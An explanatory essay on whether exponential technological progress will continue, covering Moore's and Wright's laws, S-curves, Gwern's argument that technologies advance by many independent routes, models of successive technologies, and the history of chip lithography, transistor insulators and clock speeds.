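# Will exponential technological progress persist? The argument from many independent routes

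## What is claimed, and the argument from many routes

Exponential technological progress is improvement by a roughly constant percentage a year over many years. The best-known example is computing. The average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital circuits, in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. Solar panels and computer storage have become cheaper in a similarly steady way. People who doubt that such trends will last point out that every technology runs into limits. Optimists reply with the argument from many routes, which is that engineers keep finding ways around the limits, and that progress would slow only if every route failed.

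### Trends, curves and two laws

A quantity on an exponential trend has a fixed doubling time, equal to ln 2 / ln(1 + r) at a growth rate of r a year. That is about 7.3 years at 10% a year and two years at 41%. The transistor counts above grew about 25-million-fold in 50 years, which is 24.6 doublings, or one every 2.03 years. An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). On an ordinary axis, the first forty years of the transistor trend would lie in the bottom twentieth of the chart.

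Single technologies tend to follow an S-curve: growth looks exponential at first, then slows and approaches a ceiling. For example, a logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve, might start at 1, almost double every year at first, and have a ceiling of 1,000. After five years it reaches 31, while a true exponential reaches 32. After ten years they reach 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen, 970 and 32,768. The S-curve's absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling, just before year ten. Someone with slightly noisy measurements from the first five years could not tell which curve they were on. An entry on technological forecasting at LessWrong, a discussion site, makes the same point in general terms and adds that no exponential in the real world has continued indefinitely.

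Moore's law began as a forecast about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a chip should carry to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components lowers the cost per component until the growing share of defective chips raises it again. The number that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore, then head of the research laboratories at Fairchild Semiconductor, saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components by 1975. The industry achieved nine doublings in that decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*.

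Ten years later he revised the rate. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into its sources. Annual doubling had produced growth of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He expected at most another factor of four from this source and continued growth from the other two, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Most people now mean this version when they speak of Moore's law. The trend slowed but continued after one of its sources ran out.

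Wright's law relates improvement to cumulative production rather than to time. In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright conjectured, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer recount, that the cost of building a given airplane in a given plant falls as a power of the number built so far. The formula is y = B·x^(−w), where y is unit cost, x is cumulative production, and B and w are positive constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, cost falls by about 20% per doubling, so a product that costs $100 today will cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a 20% rate for solar panels, averaged over several studies. Their price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019 while cumulative capacity doubled about 21 times. Those two endpoints imply a fall of about 24% per doubling.

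Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart in practice. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, and cost falls exponentially at rate m, then cost also follows Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, examined 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production doubles every three years, cost drops by about 7% a year. If production then slows to doubling every six years, Wright's law implies a drop of under 4% a year, while Moore's law, read as a function of time, implies that cost keeps falling by about 7%.

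### Three meanings of "progress will persist"

The phrase can mean that a single technology will keep improving, for example that vacuum tubes or silicon transistors will keep shrinking. This version is the hardest to defend over a long period because individual technologies tend to follow S-curves.

The claim can also be about one measure of performance, whatever technology supplies it. The blog post *moores law over 125 years* (2023) follows a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil of the computing power that $1,000 buys, from the mechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census through electromechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to modern chips. The measure kept rising even though no device on the chart lasted. The post estimates that growth sped up, from doubling every two years for most of the period to doubling every year for the last 35. Nagy and colleagues point out that a computer has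 a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a cost, and that no single number captures its performance. A forecast that "computing" will keep improving is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity will improve.

The broadest reading is that technology as a whole keeps its pace. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) comes close with a "Generalized Moore's Law", under which every technological domain improves exponentially, each at its own rate. Our World in Data disagrees, at least about cost. It says that most technologies, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, do not get exponentially cheaper as production accumulates. Nagy and colleagues' 62 series do not settle the disagreement, because the researchers used whatever data they could find with at least ten years of both cost and production, and technologies that someone thought worth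 tracking for a decade are probably not a fair sample of all technologies. Even if every domain did improve exponentially, there is no agreed unit for adding up lasers, vaccines and beer, so it is unclear what observation would show that the overall pace had changed.

All three readings need a stated period, because nobody serious thinks this kind of growth lasts forever. Moore's forecast covered ten years, and the Computer History Museum's *2015*, a page on the fiftieth anniversary of his law, lists a later paper of his under the title "No Exponential Is Forever". If transistor counts doubled every two years for another century from 2021, one chip would hold as many transistors as there are atoms in three kilograms of silicon. The open question is whether a given measure will keep improving at about its present rate for the next ten or twenty years. The argument from many routes applies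 most directly to the measure, because the improvement can come from any technology.

### The argument

In *Technology Forecasting* (2014), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that most technological goals are disjunctive, meaning that any one way of reaching them is enough. However many dead ends engineers try first, the technology has not failed, because "to fail it must fail in all ways". People achieved flight with balloons, propellers, jets and rockets, and did not need to copy a bird's wing. Gwern thinks pessimists mistakenly treat technologies as conjunctive, meaning that every part has to work. They reason that goal D needs component C1, which needs B1, which needs A1, and that because A1 looks infeasible, D will not happen. This may be a perfectly sound criticism of one design, but as a forecast it leaves out A2 and A3, as well as quite different designs that reach D without anything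 like A.

Gwern does not number his steps. Applied to a trend over twenty years, the span he suggests for extrapolating one, they come out like this:

1. The goal is a function, such as cheaper computation, and any route that delivers the function counts.
2. Many routes to the goal exist, including some that nobody has thought of yet.
3. So improvement stops within twenty years only if every route fails within twenty years.
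4. Evidence that the current technology will reach its ceiling is evidence about one route.
5. It is improbable that every route will fail within twenty years.
6. Therefore improvement will probably continue for twenty years, and a forecaster who predicts its end needs grounds for expecting every route to fail.

Steps 1 to 4 support the modest conclusion that showing today's technology will reach its limits does not show that the trend will end. That seems plainly right, and many people who forecast doom ignore it. But a lack of proof that the trend will end is not yet a reason to expect it to continue. The forecast in step 6 rests on step 5, a claim about probabilities that Gwern leaves mostly implicit.

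His main illustration is the vacuum tube, the glass valve that did the switching in early electronic computers. Suppose an engineer of that era had correctly shown, for good physical reasons, that tubes would soon stop shrinking. He would still have been wrong to conclude that computers would always be the size of ENIAC, the room-filling American machine of the 1940s, because transistors replaced tubes. Gwern adds that any exponential may turn out to be a stack of S-curves. He is using "Moore's law" loosely here, since Moore counted components on integrated circuits, which never included vacuum tubes. The example works for computing power per dollar but not for the quantity that Moore plotted.

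He also cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), in May 1942 the scientists in charge had four unproven ways to make material for a bomb. Gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation would each separate the useful uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and a nuclear reactor would produce plutonium. The scientists could not tell which was most promising, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and took the other three straight to full scale. The experts still could not rank these reliably. The November decisions placed gaseous diffusion behind the reactor and the electromagnetic plant, but within weeks a review committee had moved it to first place.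 The prospects of any one process were therefore a poor basis for forecasting the outcome of the whole project.

The case is limited as evidence about trends, though. Gwern chose it knowing that it had worked, and a fair test would include projects that tried several routes and failed on all of them. The government could keep three expensive routes open because, as Gwern says, money was no object. The goal was also a single achievement, whereas a trend requires repeated successes, each on schedule.

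### The exceptions Gwern grants

Gwern accepts the pessimist's reasoning in two kinds of case. In the first, a proof covers every route at once. If thermodynamics or information theory rules out the goal itself, no workaround will help. His example is cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Proof that the brain loses all the relevant information within minutes or hours of death would refute it. Multiplying guesses about each step (10% that the patient dies in a hospital, 10% that freezing happens in time, and so on) would not, because most of those steps have alternatives. He recommends that forecasters ask whether thermodynamics, evolution or economics sets a hard bound on the whole system, so he does not limit such bounds to physics.

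Real impossibility results often cover less than they seem to. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, and no one knows a method that is both exact and fast for every large case. Gwern notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that by 2007 researchers had nonetheless found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. The mathematics was correct, but it concerned exact answers in the worst case, and an approximate answer was good enough.

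The other exception is a step that every version of a technology must pass and that has only one known method. Gwern contrasts two ways of producing a human genome with many chosen traits. Iterated embryo selection would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them, select among the embryos, turn those back into stem cells and repeat the cycle many times. Changing cells in these ways is so delicate that he thinks there is probably only one effective procedure, and if it fails, the whole cycle fails. Genome synthesis would write the DNA from scratch, and chemists have several methods of joining its building blocks and proposals for more. Embryo selection had a considerable head start when he wrote, but he bet on synthesis because a field that gets stuck on one method of synthesis can move to another.

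### What the argument assumes

The argument can support a forecast only if many routes exist. *Are technologies inevitable*, an essay on the Progress Forum, notes that inventors combine existing technologies and that the number of combinations is enormous, which suggests that many routes do exist. But it also notes that only a small part of them may be useful. The argument does not need dozens of routes, though. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle 2011) reports that RAND Corporation economists who studied weapons research in the 1950s concluded that extra parallel attempts add little beyond the third or fourth.

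The routes also have to fail independently, or nearly so. Ten routes that all need the same budget, material or physical effect may be little safer than one. Lenfle asks whether the Manhattan Project's trials were independent. They shared a budget and competed for scarce wartime supplies.

The argument works only if one successful route is enough. That was nearly true of the Manhattan Project, although Lenfle finds that its managers combined methods and added new ones rather than choosing a winner, as the textbook account says they did. For a trend to continue, a new route must deliver improvement at the old rate, not just some improvement. When Moore revised his forecast in 1975, the surviving routes could not maintain that rate.

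Finally, one of the routes has to succeed in time to keep the trend going. Gwern himself observes in *Timing Technology* that forecasters are often right about what will be possible but much worse at predicting when. If a measure that doubles every two years stalls for ten years before a successor arrives, it will be at one thirty-second of its trend value, and it will stay at that fraction even if improvement resumes at the old rate.

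## How successive technologies can produce one steady trend

The best-known example of new technologies arriving in time to continue a trend comes from computing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) charts the computing power that $1,000 buys, using 49 "famous" calculators and computers. Kurzweil sorts them into five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relay machines such as those Britain built to break codes in the Second World War, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over when the old one nears its limits. Computing power per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year when he wrote. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth technology.

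Kurzweil calls this pattern a law and, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), takes it to prove that the Singularity, a future burst of change too fast for people to follow, is inevitable. But he chose the machines and drew the boundaries between them after he knew the outcome. Machines become famous partly by being the fastest or cheapest of their day, so a list of famous ones probably leaves out the disappointing ones. The count of five also depends on where the boundaries are drawn. Someone else could merge the relay machines with the electromechanical calculators, or split integrated circuits into several generations, and count three handovers or ten from the same data.

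The choice of measure raises a similar problem. According to Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, Moore tracked many quantities, including cost per transistor, number of pins and logic speed, but the number of components per chip was the one that formed a neat curve. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* describes how people then stretched a claim about manufacturing costs to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development.

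Other data suggest a shorter exponential. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2001) estimated that computing became perhaps ten times more efficient in the century before the Second World War. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time would give a thousandfold gain between 1910 and 1940 alone. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by 55% a year, doubling every 1.6 years. Nordhaus's later paper, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, also reports a major break in the trend around the war. If he is right, the machines before electronics hardly belong to the exponential, which then contains two or three handovers, depending on whether one counts the arrival of the vacuum tubes that began it. The trend did continue through those handovers, but they are too few to be much help in forecasting the next one.

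### When each technology replaces the last

Suppose a new technology arrives every T years, with a ceiling r times that of the one before. After t years there have been t/T handovers, so the ceiling is r^(t/T) = e^(t·ln(r)/T) times the original. The long-run growth rate is therefore ln(r)/T, and the doubling time is T·ln(2)/ln(r).

If each ceiling is ten times higher than the last and a new technology arrives every 6.6 years, the measure doubles every two years, or every three years if the technologies arrive ten years apart. The shape of the individual S-curves does not affect the long-run rate, as long as each technology climbs in roughly the same way. If the ratio between successive ceilings (r) and the time between technologies (T) vary irregularly around stable averages, the long-run rate is the average of ln(r) divided by the average of T.

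Up close, a trend of this kind rises in steps, which Kurzweil points out as small S-curves in two of his other charts. If each technology nears its ceiling before the next takes over, the measure stays within a factor of r of a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Nordhaus puts the total gain since manual computing at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, or more than twelve factors of ten. A tenfold deviation is easy to miss on a chart covering that range, but with a two-year doubling time it amounts to 6.6 years of progress. So a line that looks straight over a century is weak evidence that the next ten years will fall on it.

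Steps of very different sizes can also produce the same growth rate. A doubling every two years, a tenfold step every 6.6 years and a hundredfold step every 13.3 years all give the same long-run trend. Larger steps make the trend depend more on each successor technology. With hundredfold steps, one failure could leave the measure flat for more than a decade.

Growth slows if the steps get smaller or the gaps get longer. In the example above, where performance doubles every two years, suppose every step stays tenfold but each gap is 20% longer than the one before. After four handovers, or about 35 years, the doubling time has risen to just over four years. The trend is no longer exponential, even though each new technology is as large an advance as the last.

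The model shows that a trend can stay steady even if every technology levels off, and it identifies the two quantities the trend depends on, r and T. It does not explain why progress is exponential, because assuming that r and T are constant already assumes exponential growth.

### When technologies multiply one another

New technologies often combine with old ones instead of displacing them. Kurzweil gives the example of a chip with twice as many transistors, each running twice as fast, which quadruples computing power. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proves a theorem about the case where overall performance is a product of several components and each component follows an S-curve. They developed the model for AI systems, but the theorem (Theorem 3.1) is general.

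It concerns k components. At time x, component i has reached a fraction s_i of its ceiling, with

s_i = σ(x − iα), where σ(u) = e^u / (1 + e^u).

Here σ is the logistic curve, and α is the time between one component's inflection point and the next. The first component reaches its inflection point at x = α, the second at 2α, and the last at kα. The theorem requires α to be at least 2, which keeps these moments well apart. Overall performance is f = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_k, and it goes through three phases:

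- Up to x = 0, f grows like e^(kx), an ordinary exponential, to within a factor of five.
- Between x = 0 and the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²).
- From the last inflection point onwards, f lies between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

The proof separates the components that have passed their inflection points from those that have not. The product of those past that point is always between 1/4 and 1, so they can add little more growth. Each of the others still grows almost exponentially, and treating them all as exponentials changes their product by at most a factor of five. That leaves a product of exponentials, which loses a factor each time a component passes its inflection point.

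The growth rate makes the result easier to see. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ln f = ln s_1 + … + ln s_k. For the logistic curve, ln σ(u) = u − ln(1 + e^u), and the derivative of this is 1 − σ(u). Therefore

growth rate of f = (1 − s_1) + (1 − s_2) + … + (1 − s_k).

A component that has barely started improving contributes almost 1 to the growth rate. At half its ceiling it contributes 0.5, and near its ceiling it contributes almost nothing. The table below shows the sum for five components with α = 4. The last column converts the sum into a doubling time, assuming that performance initially doubled every two years.

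| Moment | Growth rate of f | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Long before the first inflection point | 5.0 | 2.0 years |
| First inflection point | 4.5 | 2.2 years |
| Second | 3.5 | 2.9 years |
| Third | 2.5 | 4.0 years |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 6.7 years |
| Fifth | 0.5 | 19 years |

Ge and colleagues write that "progress continues exponentially until the final inflection point", although they add that the base of the exponential shrinks along the way. If "exponential" means growth by a constant percentage a year, the quoted claim is too strong, because the middle phase bends steadily downwards on a logarithmic scale. Growth from a fixed stock of components therefore slows well before the last component levels off. But with noisy data, an observer might easily miss the change from 2.0 to 2.2 years.

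To keep the growth rate at 5, a new component would have to start each time an old one levelled off. In the theorem, however, all k components improve exponentially from the beginning, including those that reach their inflection points last, and a component near zero keeps the whole product near zero. This is a strange way to represent a technology that nobody has invented yet. A more natural choice is the factor 1 + (r − 1)s, where s follows an S-curve from 0 to 1, so the factor equals 1 before the invention and then rises to r. Ge and colleagues use a factor of this form when they fit their model to AI data. Each such factor adds ln(r) to the logarithm of performance in a single burst. If one burst comes every T years, the average growth rate is ln(r)/T, as in the replacement model. Long-run growth therefore depends on how much each new technology adds and how often new ones arrive, whether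 they replace the older technologies or multiply them.

It matters, however, that each new technology multiplies the total. If each added the same amount instead, growth would be linear. After ten additions the next would be a 10% improvement, and after twenty only 5%. Ge and colleagues accept that validating their assumption of multiplication still needs substantial work.

### Why improvement might be proportional at all

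Both models assume that each advance multiplies performance by a similar factor. One explanation comes from Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), which models manufacturers as searching at random within a fixed population of technological possibilities. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a short derivation for a product with a single component. The product's cost c lies between 0 and 1, and each attempt draws a new cost at random from that range. The draw beats the current cost with probability c, and a successful draw lowers the cost by c/2 on average. The expected fall per attempt is therefore c × c/2, or c²/2. Each success halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer in the same proportion. The exact average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), so it is a tenth of its starting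 value after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99.

This is Wright's law with attempts in place of cumulative production, and with an exponent w of 1. Most products improve more slowly, which McNerney and colleagues attribute to interactions between a product's parts. In their model, changing one component alters the costs of d components, including itself, and engineers keep the change only if it lowers the combined cost of those components. The exponent is then w = 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of any one component. If γd is 3, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a typical figure for real products, and a tenfold cut takes a thousand times as many attempts.

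When some components affect more parts than others, the slowest-improving component eventually dominates the cost of the whole product. A design with one such bottleneck improves in rare, large steps, but if many components are equally slow, their separate jumps average out and the product improves smoothly. Smooth improvement could therefore reflect the structure of a design. McNerney and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing engineers' charts of how components depend on each other with the cost histories of the same technologies. They expect the test to be difficult because it is hard to measure γ, the difficulty of improving a component, or to count attempts at improvement.

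These search models imply exponential improvement over time only if the number of attempts also grows exponentially. With w = 1 and a constant number of attempts a year, cost falls by about 9% a year after ten years and 5% a year after twenty. Muth's theory predicts that cost reduction will eventually stop, because a fixed population of possibilities has a best member. McNerney and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a cheaper version of each component always exists. Both models describe improvement within one design. A new design could have a different exponent, and the models do not predict when one will appear.

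Some evidence suggests that steady progress has required growing effort. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, which also treats research as sampling from possible techniques, tries to explain why research inputs have grown rapidly while productivity growth has not increased. On this view, a trend could slow just because the number of researchers stopped growing, even if many routes were still open.

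Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer a reason why the number of attempts at invention would grow. New ideas are combinations of old ones, so a larger pool of ideas gives inventors more to combine. In their simulation, inventors at each step try half as many combinations as there are ideas. If a quarter of these succeed, the pool grows by an eighth per step, indefinitely. But this version of the simulation counts endless reuse of the same few ideas as progress. When they allow each combination to use a basic idea only once, ten basic ideas yield at most 1,023 ideas in all, and the size of the pool follows an S-curve.

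New basic ideas, meaning first practical uses of natural effects, can restart growth when combinations run out. Each one roughly doubles the number of possible combinations. Basnet and Magee assume that these ideas come from advances in science, which in turn depend on better instruments. In runs that began with five basic ideas and gained new ones slowly, the pool of ideas repeatedly stopped growing, and its average growth rate was between a third and a half of the unrestricted rate. One run that began with ten grew smoothly for a long time and stalled only later, when the combinations ran out before new basic ideas arrived. A forecaster who saw only the smooth part would have had no warning of the stall. Basnet and Magee also assume, optimistically, that inventors' capacity to try combinations grows as fast as the pool.

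It also suggests why rates differ so much between technologies, from 3% to 65% a year in the data that Basnet and Magee cite. The same flow of ideas produces faster improvement where parts interact less and small design changes have larger effects. For example, shrinking a chip's features by 10% raises the computations per second in a given volume by 37%, because that measure rises with the inverse cube of feature size. A blast furnace's capacity per dollar, by contrast, rises only in proportion to its width.

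Kurzweil proposes a stronger feedback. He assumes that computing power is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes its growth exponential. He adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself keep rising. His equations include neither the limits of each technology nor the switch from one technology to the next, so they assume that successors arrive on time without explaining why. They also predict acceleration, which recent data do not support. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly when they included new types of chip and cloud computing, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

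### When an industry makes the trend its target

A more ordinary explanation is that companies plan to stay on the trend. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software from many firms, and each of these is of little use until the others are ready. The industry therefore drew up shared roadmaps of what each generation would require and by when. The basic step was to shrink every dimension by about 30%, which halves the area of each component and doubles the number that fit on a chip. Firms had reason to stay on schedule, because they risked losing customers if they fell behind and might find their suppliers weren't ready if they ran far ahead.

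Unlike blind search, coordination of this kind can make T regular, but it cannot create a route where none exists. A roadmap that required cars to double their fuel economy every two years would soon fail, even if manufacturers sincerely adopted it. Firms probably choose a trend as their target because they have been meeting it, so the target is partly a result of the trend. Roadmaps also cannot explain progress in computing before Moore's 1965 article.

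If targets do help to sustain a trend, a slowdown could come with little warning. Firms can keep performance on trend for a while by spending more on each generation. Once enough of them doubt that the next generation is feasible or worth the money, each has less reason to prepare for it, and they may all fall behind schedule together. Forecasters would have a better chance of anticipating this if they tracked the cost of each generation as well as its performance.

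### From ceilings to successors

On any of these accounts, the forecast depends on whether successors will keep arriving often enough and with large enough gains. A forum post, *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves*, argues that a growth model is incomplete until it includes the inputs to growth and how fast they are used up. For a forecast of ten or twenty years, the relevant inputs are the successors already in development, the money and researchers behind them, and the flow of new basic ideas from science.

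## Computing since 1965: predicted ends, workarounds and trends that stopped

Since at least 1977, engineers and journalists have predicted that chips would soon stop shrinking. Many gave sound physical reasons, but transistor counts kept rising. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS*, a chapter from the French research institute CEA-LETI, describes technical papers that predicted a barrier at 1 micrometre, then at 100 nanometres, then at 10 nanometres. All of these predictions had been wrong up to the time the chapter was written. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a nanometre, or nm, is a thousandth of a micrometre.) Other computing trends did stop. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, grew exponentially for about thirty years, then levelled off in the mid-2000s, although the industry badly wanted the growth to continue and tried many ways to sustain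 it.

### Printing finer lines

Chipmakers print circuits with light. A lamp or laser shines through a patterned mask, and lenses focus the image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructs how experts concluded in 1977 that this process, optical lithography, was close to its limit. The smallest feature that it can print is

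k₁ × wavelength / NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the optics, the coating and the control of the process. The experts put k₁ at about 1 and NA at no more than 0.167, and they doubted that wavelengths below about 240 nm would be practical. This gave a limit of 240/0.167, or about 1,400 nm. They expected X-rays or beams of electrons, which have far shorter wavelengths, to take over.

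The formula was right, but the NA figure of 0.167 depended on the lens designs and factory tolerances of the time. A larger lens prints finer lines but leaves less room for error in the distance to the wafer. This margin, the depth of focus, equals k₂ × wavelength / NA², with k₂ at 0.5, and manufacturers wanted it to be three times the smallest feature. Setting 0.5/NA² equal to 3/NA gives an NA of 0.167. By the early 1990s manufacturers had learned to work with a ratio of about one to one, which allows an NA of 0.5 and features of 480 nm, and Nikon and Canon had learned to make the bigger lenses. Better coatings and process control had also cut k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. The laboratory value lowers the limit to 240 nm.

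A forecaster who considered only the alternatives to optical lithography would have missed these developments, and those alternatives did badly. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography by the time Henderson wrote. According to the industry site SemiWiki, IBM's effort rested on the false assumption that optical lithography could not print features smaller than 250 nm.

Henderson also recorded the next forecast, in which experts put the limit at about 200 nm and expected the industry to need a replacement for light within three or four years. Around 1997 Moore told Gibbs, in *Gordon E. Moore*, that the industry was printing 250 nm lines with light and would probably reach 130 nm. He remembered when the accepted limit was one micrometre.

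Manufacturers later moved to 193 nm light and adopted immersion lithography, which fills the gap between lens and wafer with water to allow a higher NA than air does. They also began to split one pattern over several exposures because, as *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* in Optics & Photonics News explains, k₁ cannot fall below 1/4 in a single exposure. Flagello, in *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, reports mass production of features about 10 nm across, or one-twentieth of the wavelength.

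Every extra exposure costs money, and cost eventually became the main reason for expecting Moore's law to end. Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law is Dead* traces the law's decline to the first double exposures. Another article there compares 193 nm light with the speed of sound in air travel. Airliners can fly faster than sound, as Concorde did, but passengers would not pay enough for it.

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light with a wavelength of about 13 nm to print in one exposure what would otherwise take several. Nothing is transparent at that wavelength, so the machines need a vacuum, a reflective mask, and mirrors instead of lenses. EUV was one of the options beyond ordinary light that Moore had described as "three equally unattractive alternatives, maybe four". It entered mass production around 2019, many years late. The newest machines enlarge the aperture again, a change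 that experts had ruled out in 1977.

### An insulator five atoms thick

In a transistor, a voltage on the gate terminal lets current flow through a channel between two other terminals. A thin layer of insulation separates the gate from the channel, and as transistors shrank, this layer had to become thinner for the gate to keep control of the current. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) describes how it went from about 100 nm to 1.2 nm, or five atoms. Electrons can leak through a layer this thin by tunnelling, a quantum effect. This leakage grew about a hundredfold between the chips of 2001 and 2003.

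Engineers had predicted this. The Register's *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs* (1999) reported Intel scientist Paul Packan's warning that designers would soon lose control of transistors made from fewer than 100 atoms. At Bell Labs, Timp (2000) calculated that leakage would make silicon dioxide, the usual insulator, impractical below 1.3 nm. The ITRS, the industry's shared roadmap, marked requirements in red if nobody knew how to meet them in a factory, and most of the requirements in red were due within five years. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, quotes the roadmap's 2001 statement that this "Red Brick Wall" could block further shrinking as early as 2003.

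In 2007 Intel put a solution into production: a thicker layer made of a different material. The gate controls the channel through capacitance, which for a layer of area A and thickness d is k·ε₀·A/d, where ε₀ is a constant and k measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4, so a material with a k of 20 can be five times as thick and give the gate the same control. Far fewer electrons tunnel through the thicker layer.

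The search for such a high-k material took about a decade. For two years every candidate trapped stray charge, until Intel's researchers built up the material one layer of atoms at a time. The first transistors with the new insulator then needed too much voltage and switched too slowly, partly because vibrations in the insulator slowed the electrons. To fix this, Intel also had to replace the silicon gate with a metal one.

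Timp's calculation was about right for silicon dioxide, which reached 1.2 nm and got no thinner. Shrinking continued with a hafnium-based material. *MOS Scaling*, by Thompson, Packan and Bohr of Intel, calls for high-k insulators so that shrinking can go on. Packan's warning described a problem that someone had to solve, but the press reported it as the end of shrinking. Lists of failed predictions probably contain many cases like this, which makes the experts look worse than they were.

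### Fins, sheets and stacks

Short channels cause a different kind of leakage, called a short-channel effect. When the source and drain are very close together, the drain's electric field reaches under the gate, and the gate can no longer switch the current off completely. In a FinFET, the channel stands up from the chip as a thin fin, and the gate controls it better because it covers three sides. Scientific American's *Moore's Law* reports that Intel built its first finned transistor in 2002 and needed nine more years to get it into mass production.

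The same article collects forecasts from those years. In 1997 the New York Times declared that the transistor was nearing its ultimate limit and quoted the head of SanDisk, a memory maker, who expected a "brick wall" in 2014. Slate announced the end of Moore's law in 2005. In 2009 Carl Anderson of IBM predicted that exponential growth would last only one or two more generations, and only for high-end chips.

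Gate-all-around transistors, the step after fins, have a channel made of thin horizontal sheets, with the gate surrounding each one. Samsung began making them in 2022, and Intel and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC followed in 2025. *Is Moore's law dead?*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, also describes stacking layers of transistors on top of one another. Chiplets are smaller chips placed side by side or stacked in one package, with short, dense connections between them.

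Stacking and chiplets add transistors without shrinking them, so they do not reduce the heat or cost of each transistor as shrinking did. Going from one layer of logic circuits to 100 would be an extraordinary feat, but it would sustain a doubling in transistor count every two years for only about 13 years.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster, and they did not make chips run hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A transistor that switches f times a second uses power of roughly

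P = C·V²·f,

where C is its capacitance and V its voltage. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor κ, which is about 1.4 per generation. Capacitance falls by κ and V² by κ², while the transistor can switch κ times as often. Its power therefore changes by (1/κ) × (1/κ²) × κ, or 1/κ². Its area also falls by κ², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. This is Dennard scaling.

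It depended on lowering the voltage, which engineers could not do for ever. The threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on has to fall along with the supply voltage for the transistor to stay fast. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 to 100 millivolts makes this leakage about ten times worse. The effect depends mainly on temperature, so smaller dimensions do not help. The 1974 paper already warned that this behaviour "does not scale as desired".

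If the voltage is fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged while twice as many fit into the same area. Heat per square millimetre doubles every generation and is 32 times as high after five. If the clock speed is also fixed, it still grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation. Around 1997 Moore told Gibbs that chips that kept getting larger, denser and faster at the trend rate would use about 40 times as much power after two generations. He added that lowering the voltage had handled the problem until then, but that there was a limit to how far it could be lowered.

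Even so, the industry's planners expected clock speeds to keep climbing. The 2001 roadmap, reproduced in Kahng (2002), forecast 11.5 GHz (billion cycles a second) in 2010, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. Kurzweil printed a clock-speed chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. According to its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the points from 2001 to 2016 came from the roadmap's 2002 update, so much of the later part of his trend was a forecast. Desktop processors ran at around 4 GHz in 2016, a seventh of the roadmap's forecast, and in 2025 the fastest peaked at about 6 GHz.

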